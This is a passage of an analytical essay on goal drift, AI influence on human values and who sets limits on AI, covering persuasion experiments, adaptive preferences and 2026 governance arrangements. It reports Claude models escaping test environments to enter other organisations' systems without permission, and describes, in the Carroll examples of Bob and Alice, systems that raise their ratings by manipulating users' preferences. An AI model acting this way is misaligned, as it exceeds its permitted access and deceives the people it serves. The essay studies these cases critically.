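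Suppose a school district wants all its 16-year-olds to be able to write a clear one-page argument without help, and 80% can. Each year the schools raise the results by half the gap between them and the goal. The district also gets used to the results and lowers the goal by a quarter of the same gap.

| Year | Goal | Performance | Measured error | Shortfall from the original goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
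| 0 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 95 | 90 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 93.8 | 92.5 | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 93.4 | 93.1 | 0.3 | 6.9 |
| In the long run | 93.3 | 93.3 | 0 | 6.7 |

The error shrinks to a quarter of its size each year, and the goal and the results meet at 93.3. The district can then truthfully report that it has met its goal, although nearly seven in every hundred pupils can't do what it originally wanted every pupil to do. Only the last column records this shortfall, which isn't measured in a feedback loop.

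If performance closes a share *a* of the gap each year, and the goal falls by a share *b* of it, they meet at

**final value = starting performance + original gap × a / (a + b)**

Here that is 80 + 20 × 2/3, or about 93.3. If the schools closed only a twentieth of the gap each year, while the goal still fell by a quarter of the gap, the two would meet at 83.3. In this model, slower improvement leaves both the goal and the results permanently lower, because people get used to poor results before anyone has time to fix them.

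A drifting goal also makes the damage from bad luck last. If the goal stayed at 100, the schools would eventually make up for any bad year. But if it drifts, and a long teachers' strike lowers results by 10 points after they have settled at 93.3, the goal falls as the schools recover, and both settle at 90. A second strike would bring them to 86.7. The Systems Thinker notes that standards can also continually rise, but in the model this happens only if the district raises its goal after good years as readily as it lowers it after bad ones.

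Meadows's remedy was to "hold goals absolute" regardless of current performance, or to set them by one's best performance rather than one's worst. This works if the original goal was right. But the district may have discovered that a few pupils have disabilities that make the test meaningless for them, and then a goal of about 93 would be better than 100. The figures in the table would be the same whether the district lowered the goal for this reason or just to match current performance.

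### Sour grapes and reverse adaptation

Philosophers had noticed a similar problem in individuals. In a fable by La Fontaine, a starving fox can't reach some grapes and declares them too green to eat. Jon Elster used the story to define adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (2016, first published in 1983) criticizes utilitarians who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that measure, keeping the fox away from the grapes does him no harm because he thinks they are sour, even though he thinks so only because he can't have them.

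Elster argued that, at the extreme, people whose preferences adapt without limit will be satisfied whatever anyone does, so a government can't use their satisfaction to decide what to do. The school district would reach this extreme, and never record another error, if its goal fell every year to match the results while the schools did nothing.

LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, for Elster, people adapt their preferences unconsciously, in reaction to the pain of wanting something out of reach. Such adaptation isn't always bad. A runner with a ruined knee may come to love swimming, and nobody would tell her that her pleasure doesn't count. Breakey observes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few commentators are willing to dismiss such preferences altogether.

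People adapt their goals to what is easy to get, as well as to what they can't have. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner called "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means" reverse adaptation. One of his examples is the American college entrance test. Computers could score multiple-choice answers cheaply, so the tests left out writing, and an official of the testing organisation reported that teachers had warned schools would stop valuing it. Schools began to teach what could be tested this way, even though the tests were supposed to measure their teaching.

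Winner also described how large organisations influence the ends they are supposed to serve. They lobby their regulators, promote the needs that their products meet, and look for a new mission when the old one is finished, as NASA did after the moon landings. He argued that the resulting needs are "not autonomous", because the organisation that meets them helped to create them. He didn't call them false, since somebody who says he must have an automatic garage door opener really does want one. He admitted that all needs depend on the society people live in, but said that deliberate stimulation of needs had become much greater than in any earlier period. That makes autonomy a matter of degree, which he gave no way to measure.

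Reverse adaptation can replace a goal as well as lower it. Suppose the school district gives every pupil an AI tutor that helps with essays and scores them. The district gets scores for these essays every night at no cost, while a test of unaided writing takes a morning and somebody has to mark it. After a few years the district judges its schools by the tutor's scores, and most parents want their children to write well with the tutor, though nobody has argued them out of the old goal of writing well unaided.

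### Institutions that need people less

Schools exist partly because states needed educated workers and soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) generalizes from such facts to argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems have also depended on human work and thought, so a government that let its people starve would soon lack taxpayers and troops.

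AI could weaken both without any AI system seizing power. If AI does most of the work, wages will no longer be the main source of people's spending power, and a state that relies on taxes from AI companies will have less reason to care what its citizens want. In terms of the shared office, people's gain falls. Kulveit and colleagues add that these losses reinforce one another, because companies that have replaced their workers can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

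Kulveit and colleagues' argument about culture bears most directly on goals. They treat ideas and customs as things that compete and spread, and until now these could spread only through people. A doctrine that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. Once AI systems also write, select and pass on ideas, an idea may spread without benefiting people, or even without their involvement. A small example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models, some of which adopt the character after a few lines of prompting.

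Depending on people has never guaranteed that a society would treat them well. The plantations of the American South depended completely on enslaved workers. Societies can also treat people well without needing their work, as rich democracies do when they pay pensions to millions of retired people. But pensioners can vote, and most of the taxpayers who support them expect to grow old. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that past societies did abhorrent things, and claim only that dependence on people limited how badly societies could treat them. This is plausible, though nobody has yet seen a society without such dependence.

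*Gradual Disempowerment* calls a system aligned to the degree that it satisfies what people want, but notes in a footnote that culture shapes what people want. This is a difficulty for the whole argument. If AI shapes the culture, people may gradually come to want whatever AI-run institutions provide, and by this definition the institutions would be getting better aligned. Kulveit and colleagues reply that one can still study how a culture affects people's welfare. That is a good answer for hunger and illness, but it is less useful for deciding whether an evening with a chatbot is as good as an evening with a neighbour, because people would judge that by the same preferences that AI may have changed.

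### Do conversations with AI change values?

An opinion concerns a particular issue, such as whether to raise a tax, while a value, such as caring more about fairness than success, affects many decisions. Goal drift in a whole society would require lasting changes in values, or at least in many opinions at once, but most of the good evidence concerns single opinions.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, covering 707 political issues. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 AI models that was trying to change their mind, and rated the statement again. A prompt that told the model to supply facts and evidence moved ratings by an average of 10.6 points relative to a control group. Among participants contacted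 again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI models with skilled human persuaders and followed people for longer. None of the human groups, which included professional canvassers and champion debaters, was as persuasive as the AI models. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 of the people whom the AI models or humans had tried to persuade rated their opinions again. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

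Two smaller experiments bear more directly on values because they concern moral judgement. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, gave 124 people 20 moral dilemmas to judge alone. A week later, each person discussed the dilemmas with a chatbot that reasoned either from fixed moral rules or from consequences. People moved towards their chatbot's outlook. When they judged alone again two weeks later, the two groups still differed by 0.53 standard deviations in their leaning towards rules and by 0.73 in their leaning towards consequences. However, the 20 dilemmas were the same each time, so some people may have remembered a conclusion about a particular case without changing their general outlook. In the second experiment, the influence carried over to people's views on public policies, which partly answers this doubt.

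Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people in Hong Kong rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's rating was above the middle of a nine-point scale, and for strictness when it was below. Where it argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Where it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, but extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people repeat them. Teng and colleagues report analyses that rule this out as the explanation, but ratings of the acts that participants discussed with a neutral chatbot had started near the middle, so they are a poor comparison.

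The study that measured values most directly found the shortest-lived effect. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas and to complete a standard values questionnaire after each dilemma. For the second dilemma, most of them talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed to help them think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The rest read a fixed text written by AI. Those who talked to a chatbot gave 0.31 to 0.43 points more weight on the questionnaire's scale to personal aims, such as achievement, relative to social ones. After the third dilemma, which everyone considered without AI, the difference had almost vanished.

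No experiment here measured a change in general values that lasted for months. But most people who use AI use it repeatedly, and an effect that fades can still build up if repeated use keeps renewing it. Suppose a weekly conversation moves a person by 2 points, and 80% of any change survives until the next week. The total levels off at 2 / (1 − 0.8), or 10 points, where the weekly loss equals the weekly gain. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that every conversation pushes in the same direction and has as much effect as the first. Whether ordinary use meets those conditions is probably the most important question the experiments leave open. The three companies' models did push Rahman and colleagues' participants in much the same direction, without being instructed to.

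*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of Claude during one week in December 2025. The researchers were from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and elsewhere. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, lead the user to hand over moral judgements, or lead the user to hand over actions such as writing to a partner. Severe cases of each kind made up less than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe cases were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

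Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, actions that went against the user's own values in 0.018%, and no cases of distorted value judgements. But their method could miss users whose goals had drifted, because one of the main signs was regret, as when a user who had sent a message drafted by Claude said "it wasn't me". Somebody whose values have changed to match the advice has nothing to regret, and so looks the same as a satisfied user.

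Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind. That matters if a company trains its models on approval. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show why with a man called Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories but would enjoy them if he came to believe them. Showing him one now scores −100, and each one after that scores +100, so the total is zero after two steps and positive from the third. A system that learns to maximise Bob's ratings over a long enough period will therefore convert him, although he wouldn't have wanted this at the start. It gets higher ratings by changing how Bob judges it, which is equivalent to lowering the goal.

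### Could people simply be learning?

People often change their goals for good reasons, and an AI system may supply those reasons. Someone who learns from a chatbot how farmers keep hens may decide to buy different eggs. It would be insulting to her to call this capture, which would mean that her goal now depends on whoever runs the system and not on her own reasons. A theory that treats every change as damage also implies that people's present values are the best they will ever have.

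The persuasion experiments give some evidence on how much of the effect was learning. In both studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Learning should depend on whether that information is true, but in the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants could hardly tell which was which. Participants were responding to reasons, but had no good way of checking them.

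Better information can't settle every case either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists adaptation, drift, learning, reflection and volition as ways in which preferences change, and points out that some changes leave a person no better informed. A man who gives up ambition for gardening at fifty may not have learned anything new, so we need some other way to tell whether the change is his own.

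One test of such a change is whether the person endorses it afterwards. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes judging a course of events partly by how far the person supports it based on their later preferences. This gives proper credit to things that are unpleasant at first, such as learning the violin. But Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to keep her off unhealthy food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than nagging, so it does that instead, and she ends up happy with a diet of fast food. This outcome passes the test because the assistant has changed the preferences by which she judges it.

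Judging the AI by Alice's original preferences would protect her, much as Meadows's fixed goals would protect the beaches, but it would also hold people to their mistakes. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging a user's unhealthy habits of thought because he approved of them at first. They compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve. Each either permitted influence that seems clearly undesirable or was so cautious that the system could do nothing in many situations.

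A third approach looks at how the change came about. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that adaptive preferences are objectionable because they depend on covert influence, which works only while the person is unaware of it. If the fox in the fable knew that he thought the grapes were sour only because he couldn't reach them, he would stop thinking so. Someone who deliberately trains herself to want less, which Elster and Colburn call character planning, already knows why her wants changed. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) applies this distinction to technology, accepting learning and character planning but rejecting manipulation and induced addiction.

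Awareness isn't quite enough, because people can know that someone is manipulating them and still give way, as gamblers do. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) therefore asks whether people accept the process that is changing their preferences. This is an improvement, but a clever system might change that acceptance too. The process at least leaves evidence that others can examine, such as a chatbot's instructions and the alternatives its users heard about. I think this makes the process a better test than later endorsement, which relies entirely on the person whose judgement is in doubt.

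The school district shows how the tests differ. Ten years ago, parents there wanted their children to write unaided, and now most want them to write well with the AI tutor. They say that every employer uses AI and that the essays are better argued than before.

If we judge the change by later endorsement, the new goal does well, since parents and pupils are happy with it. But pupils who have never worked out an argument alone on paper can't compare the two ways of writing. If we judge it by the original goal, the change is for the worse, as pocket calculators probably would have been. We can't tell much from either result about whether the parents learned something.

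We can learn more from how the parents' goal changed. Suppose their main source of information was a monthly report from the company that sells the tutor, and the report gave pupils higher scores for using the tutor more. Most parents wouldn't know this, and they might well reconsider if they did, which is Colburn's sign of covert influence. If instead the school board had published results for unaided writing next to the tutor's scores, and teachers who disliked the tutor had spoken at board meetings, the same change of goal would look much more like learning.

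One can also ask whether the parents in the fable would still choose the new goal if the old one were easy to reach. Suppose unaided writing took only a month to teach. Parents who still saw no point in it have probably changed their minds about its value, while parents who would want it back at once had only got used to doing without it. Teng and colleagues' chatbot moved people towards strictness or leniency depending on its instructions, so a parent might also ask whether a tutor company with a different product would have convinced her of the opposite. Hearing from both companies would be a fairer test than hearing from only one.

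The district can't repeat the past, but it can preserve the evidence needed to answer these questions. Each year it could ask a sample of pupils to write a page by hand and publish how the results compare with the original goal of 100. It could also leave a few schools without the tutor, for families who prefer that, so that parents can see the alternative. Neither measure would require anyone to return to the old goal. Both cost money, and the company has little reason to pay, so the parents would need a school board willing to insist on them.

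## Who sets the limits and targets for AI today?

Nobody holds a position for AI like that of a school board, which voters elect partly so that it can insist on things like a test of unaided writing. Legislatures, officials, company boards and courts each set some of the limits on AI. Four questions help to compare these limits: what people measure, who chose the value, who may change it, and what happens after a breach.

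### The European Union's number and the companies' criteria

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places extra duties on developers that use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose model. The law presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of very large-scale harm. The European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on this threshold, and the European Commission can change it unless the Parliament or the governments object.

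The figure only determines which developers have the extra duties. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, but the Act doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Under a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025, each company that signs the safety chapter writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, including measurable levels of capability, and justifies them to the Commission's AI Office. The experts who drafted the code chose some of the risks that companies must examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and people losing control of the model.

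Suppose two companies test whether a model helps novices grow a dangerous virus. One company calls the risk unacceptable if one novice in twenty succeeds, and the other only if one in five does. If one in ten succeeds, the first company must hold the model back, while the second may release it. Both could claim to follow the code, though the AI Office might reject the second company's reasons. In Ashby's terms, the law requires an acceptable set but leaves the company to propose its contents.

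This arrangement is reasonable in some ways, because the companies know their models best and testing methods change too fast for a statute. An official who can reject a weak justification also has some influence over the value. The Act gave the Commission power from August 2026 to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater, and to have a model restricted or recalled. But these powers are much clearer than the level of risk that would count as a breach.

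The 10²⁵ threshold can also become a poor indicator of capability without anyone changing it. If engineers learn to get the same capability from a tenth of the computation, an equally capable successor to a model just above the threshold today would fall well below it. The Commission can designate such a model individually, but only after someone notices it.

### A company's own thresholds

Under its Preparedness Framework, for example, OpenAI chooses the capability thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed them, and decides which safeguards are enough. The April 2025 version tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability if it could give a novice with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may still release the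 model if its safeguards reduce the risk enough. An internal group advises on whether they do, senior managers decide, and a committee of the board can reverse the decision.

The same version allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change and satisfy itself that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. The clause has a sensible purpose, because a company that withholds something its rival already sells may lose customers without protecting anybody. But it makes the reference value depend on other companies' conduct. A company with this clause can let its limit drift towards a competitor's, much as the school district let its goal drift towards its own results. If every company had such a clause, the least careful one would have considerable influence over the rest.

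### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
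2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The company's control system is quite thorough. It has sensors, people who check them, and directors who receive their reports. But no part of the system specifies how good at cyberattacks a model may become before the company must stop training it.

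The Accord comes closest to setting a definite value where it asks companies to ensure that their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. The acceptable number of such incidents is presumably zero. Mascellino connects this wording with recent incidents disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Canguilhem would have expected people to agree on such a visible ill. But "unintended" still refers to the intentions of the company that runs the model.

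The Accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, each company also "will aim" to have a board committee review its compliance by the end of January, which is a weaker commitment.

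An auditor could therefore start work a month before there is a minimum standard. That may not matter much, since auditors need time to learn how a company works, and Stan notes that they have no deadline for finishing. But a company that learns how well its controls perform before it writes the minimum standard will be tempted to set the standard just below that level. It would then pass its first audit without improving anything.

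The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn these into law, but it creates no legal duties itself. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a means of enforcement, and that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the agreement a start. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research institute at Harvard, thought only robust liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the danger.

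Public promises with dates put some pressure on companies, because on 1 January a journalist can ask each of them for the name of its auditor. It is much harder to learn whether a minimum standard is any good, especially if the company keeps it confidential.

### A framework that the public can't read

Secrecy is already a problem with another American arrangement. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary federal framework for reviewing frontier models, the most capable ones. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that leading AI companies met officials at the White House in August to clear up confusion about the rules, and that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the framework and develop it in the open.

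The framework may well contain demanding limits, and officials have good reasons to hide parts of it, such as the questions they use to test whether a model can help build a weapon. But they could publish a threshold without publishing the test, as examiners publish a pass mark but not the questions. Von Foerster wanted people to state their purposes so that others could dispute them, and outsiders cannot dispute a limit that only officials and companies have read.

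### Reasonable care

In negligence suits, American courts apply their own reference value, which is reasonable care. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to keep this. He argues that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI law should not protect them from such claims. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this argument with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei also wants any federal law to be mainly a floor, so that states can go further.

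Judges and juries decide what "reasonable care" requires in each case, rather than applying a fixed number, and their decisions influence later ones, much as Vickers described. Here people outside the industry do set the value, but they can do so only after somebody has suffered harm and found out who caused it, which is a serious drawback if the harm is very large.

| Arrangement | What people measure | Who chose the value | Who may change it | After a breach |
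|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Computation used in training | European Parliament and governments | Commission, unless Parliament or governments object | Fines, restriction or recall |
| EU code of practice | Results of companies' risk tests | Each company, which must justify it | The company, under the AI Office's eye | Commission can act under the Act |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Three kinds of capability | OpenAI | OpenAI | Managers decide, and a board committee can reverse them |
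| White House Accord | Capabilities, alignment and whether controls work | Each company, by 31 January 2027 | The companies | No penalty announced |
| Negligence law | Harm, and the care taken to avoid it | Courts | Courts and legislatures | Damages |

### How fast should AI develop?

The table leaves out how fast AI should develop, which people argue about constantly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that companies need to slow down as well as steer. He proposes a law with five elements. Three cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside the companies. The other two would limit speed, one by preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would develop their successors by themselves, and the other by pacing frontier development more generally.

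Anthropic has also slowed down a little on its own. It delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that it had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted this. Anthropic raised its own reference value, as the runner did when she cut her target time. This is the opposite of goal drift and deserves credit. The people who raised the standard will also judge when the company has met it, and they could lower it again.

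When one company delays a model, the frontier may slow by less than the company does. Suppose Anthropic would have finished its model four weeks before its nearest rival, but delays it by six weeks while nobody else slows down. The rival then finishes first, and the world's most advanced model arrives four weeks late instead of six. If Anthropic had been in second place, its delay wouldn't have slowed the frontier at all. Everybody with a machine in Anna and Ben's office had some influence on the temperature, but the fastest developer alone determines when a new capability first appears. Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that slowing the frontier by much more than that would take an agreement or a law.

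People want AI development to move at very different speeds. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. Trump opposes slowing down because he fears China would gain an advantage.

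*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults that ended on 28 September 2026, the day before the companies signed the Accord. In the survey, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was about right. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was too quick, as did 54% of Republicans. The margin of error for the whole sample was 2.9 percentage points.

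Amodei's reasons for Anthropic's delay concerned security and alignment. The delay matched what the majority wanted, but this doesn't mean that the majority set the pace. If it had, the company's timetable would change with public opinion, and nothing in the explanation suggests that it would.

The survey also can't supply a reference value for speed. Somebody who wants AI to advance 10% more slowly gives the same answer as somebody who wants to ban it, so the answers show that there is an error but not how large it is. Beer's approval meters would have had the same limitation.

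Slowing AI development doesn't determine its direction. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) quote Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, as an example of people who fear for their jobs. He told the Associated Press that he could imagine self-driving trucks running up and down the I-35 motorway day and night. If AI developed at half the speed, the trucks would arrive later and he would still lose his job. He would benefit only if the country used the extra time, for example to train drivers for other work or to decide that every truck needs a person in the cab. Deutsch would have said that a slower pace reduces the load on a government, which makes steering easier but doesn't set the goal.

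Other answers in the survey do concern direction. According to Ortutay and Sanders, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted it to protect workers. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. A government has to balance these priorities, which can conflict, as innovation and jobs do in Theusch's case. It is also unclear whom people would trust to balance them. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said that neither could be trusted to do a good job.

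### When companies ask the public

Two companies have asked the public what their models should do. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals online. The participants contributed more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. Researchers selected statements with wide support, merged those that overlapped and rewrote them as a constitution. They then trained one model on this constitution and another on one written by Anthropic's staff.

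The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas, but the public's emphasized objectivity and accessibility more. The models performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias. Anthropic kept that model as an experiment, and later took one principle from the exercise, about respect for people with disabilities, into the constitution of its commercial model, Claude. The participants could see a real result, but Anthropic had decided whom to invite, how to merge their statements and how much of the outcome to use.

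In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in different countries to rank possible answers to difficult requests and explain their rankings. It compared the results with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI adopted some of the changes their answers suggested and declined others.

In both exercises, people could explain what they wanted, not just approve or disapprove. OpenAI's exercise began with a document its staff had already written, which made small corrections more likely than a fresh start. Anthropic's let participants propose rules themselves, so it came closer to letting the public set the direction. The public's vote did not bind either company.

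### Where collective choice could enter

Both consultations concerned fine-tuning, the stage at which a developer adjusts a trained model's behaviour. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that people also have an interest in many earlier and later decisions. They match the stages of development with voting methods, using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision.

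| Stage | What people could decide | A way of combining their views |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising a use | Whether to build the system and which tests it must pass | Vote for a set of tests, and take medians for the thresholds |
| Collecting data | The mix of sources and what to exclude | Divide the data into shares that reflect people's preferences |
| Labelling data | What to do when annotators disagree | Take a vote, or record the disagreement in the label |
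| Choosing a design | Trade-offs such as accuracy against energy use | Vote among workable designs, or let groups veto some |
| Fine-tuning | Which principles the model should follow | Vote for a set of principles |
| Deploying the system | Whether it has passed the agreed tests | Decide explicitly and together |
| Running the system | Which sources and principles guide its answers | Agree on general rules beforehand |

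Taking the median, as advised, can give a very different result from taking the average. Suppose an employer wants to use AI to filter job applications, and five groups each name the largest gap they would accept between the success rates of men and women. They choose 1, 2, 3, 5 and 20 percentage points. The average is 6.2 and the median, the middle value, is 3. If the last group asks for 90 points instead of 20, the average rises to 20.2 and the median stays at 3. Exaggerating therefore doesn't help the last group under a median rule, whereas in the shared office an agent with enough gain could move the temperature almost to its own target.

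Choosing the most popular principles for an AI constitution can exclude those of a large minority. If 60 of 100 voters support ten principles about free expression, the other 40 support ten about preventing harm, and the constitution has room for only ten, all ten will be about free expression. A proportional rule would give the first group six principles and the second four. Bachmann and colleagues point out that Anthropic's 2023 method did not formally guarantee proportional representation. But under a proportional rule, principles from opposing groups are likely to conflict when the model answers a real question, and somebody has to decide which should prevail.

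Few of today's arrangements use even the simplest of these methods. The EU's Act does ban some uses outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring, so elected legislators have made a few of the decisions in the table's first row. Under the Accord, each company sets the minimum standards for its own controls. Bachmann and colleagues warn that a company can also dismiss public views on design by appealing to technical necessity. Yet people who couldn't choose between two designs may still have a good opinion about how much electricity a model should use.

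Their paper also suggests how to test whether a finished system responds to people. They describe the system as a function:

Y = f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ)

*X* is a user's request, *Y* is the system's answer, and each *P* is what one affected group wants the system to do. Voting theory has a standard requirement, called anonymity, that everyone's preferences count equally. A system can meet it by ignoring everyone's preferences and answering from the request alone, Y = f(X), because this treats all the groups alike. A better check is to produce one answer with the groups' preferences and another without them. If all the groups prefer the answer that ignores their preferences, something has gone wrong with the consultation. An auditor could count how often this happens.

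Bachmann and colleagues leave the developer out of the *n* groups because it decides what the function *f* will be, including how much each *P* counts. They would like people to settle these weights democratically as well, perhaps through a council that deliberates with expert advice, but they don't specify who should sit on it. The choice of members matters in their own example, a chatbot that helps secondary school pupils choose a university course. Its answers take account of preferences from educational authorities, parents' associations and eight institutions that each want a prominent place in the reply, while the pupils only type in the questions.

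## Is a society that only regulates AI in control of it?

The pupils who use that chatbot may live in a country that regulates it strictly. Inspectors could test whether it gives false information about universities or steers girls away from engineering, and withdraw it if it did. They could do this without anybody asking whether pupils should get such advice from a machine at all. Whether such a country controls AI depends partly on what "control" means, and there are at least three definitions.

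### Three definitions of control

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, rather than as power over something. They point out that a farmer who can't cook stays hungry after a great harvest. Likewise, a country might have complete power over its AI systems and still not get what it wants. Their definition also excludes results that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise.

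They give four conditions that a person or group must meet to be in control:

1. It can set goals, and reset them when its wishes or circumstances change.
2. It has a working loop that senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes.
3. It has requisite variety, or enough different responses to the disturbances it meets.
4. The goals of its parts agree well enough with its own.

A regulator who had never chosen a goal could meet the last three conditions, and Chin and colleagues warn that those three are not enough. The first condition applies at several levels, from ideals such as a fair society down to everyday operational goals. In one of their examples, a tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can change his route, his flight or his destination. If he refuses to change even the route, he may lose the whole holiday. A society that could adjust only the pass mark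 of a safety test would be in a similar position if one of its larger goals turned out to be a mistake.

Chin and colleagues also distinguish being in control of a particular goal from being in control without qualification. You are in control of a particular goal if you have a reliable way of achieving it, even if somebody else set it. To be in control without qualification, you must also be free to set the goal yourself. A country that reliably stops people from using AI to make viruses is in control of that goal, but it may have no say in what else AI does.

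Humanity is the hardest case because it has no central authority, explicit objectives or designed control loop. Chin and colleagues think its goals emerge from interactions among billions of people and their institutions. They describe control at this scale as a collective capacity to set and reset the goals "that determine what future it inhabits". They think some of the means to do this already exist, such as the United Nations' development goals and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which many countries agreed to. They suggest that the slowness of such institutions may be an advantage, because it gives people time to find out whether a new goal benefits them. That seems right for religions, which are among their examples, but slow institutions may not keep up with AI companies, which release new models every few months.

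Their definition has a weakness for large groups. They let an observer infer a group's goals from its behaviour, which works well for mathematicians, who pursue new theorems together although nobody set them that goal. But an observer using the same method would infer that Anna and Ben share the goal of 21 degrees.

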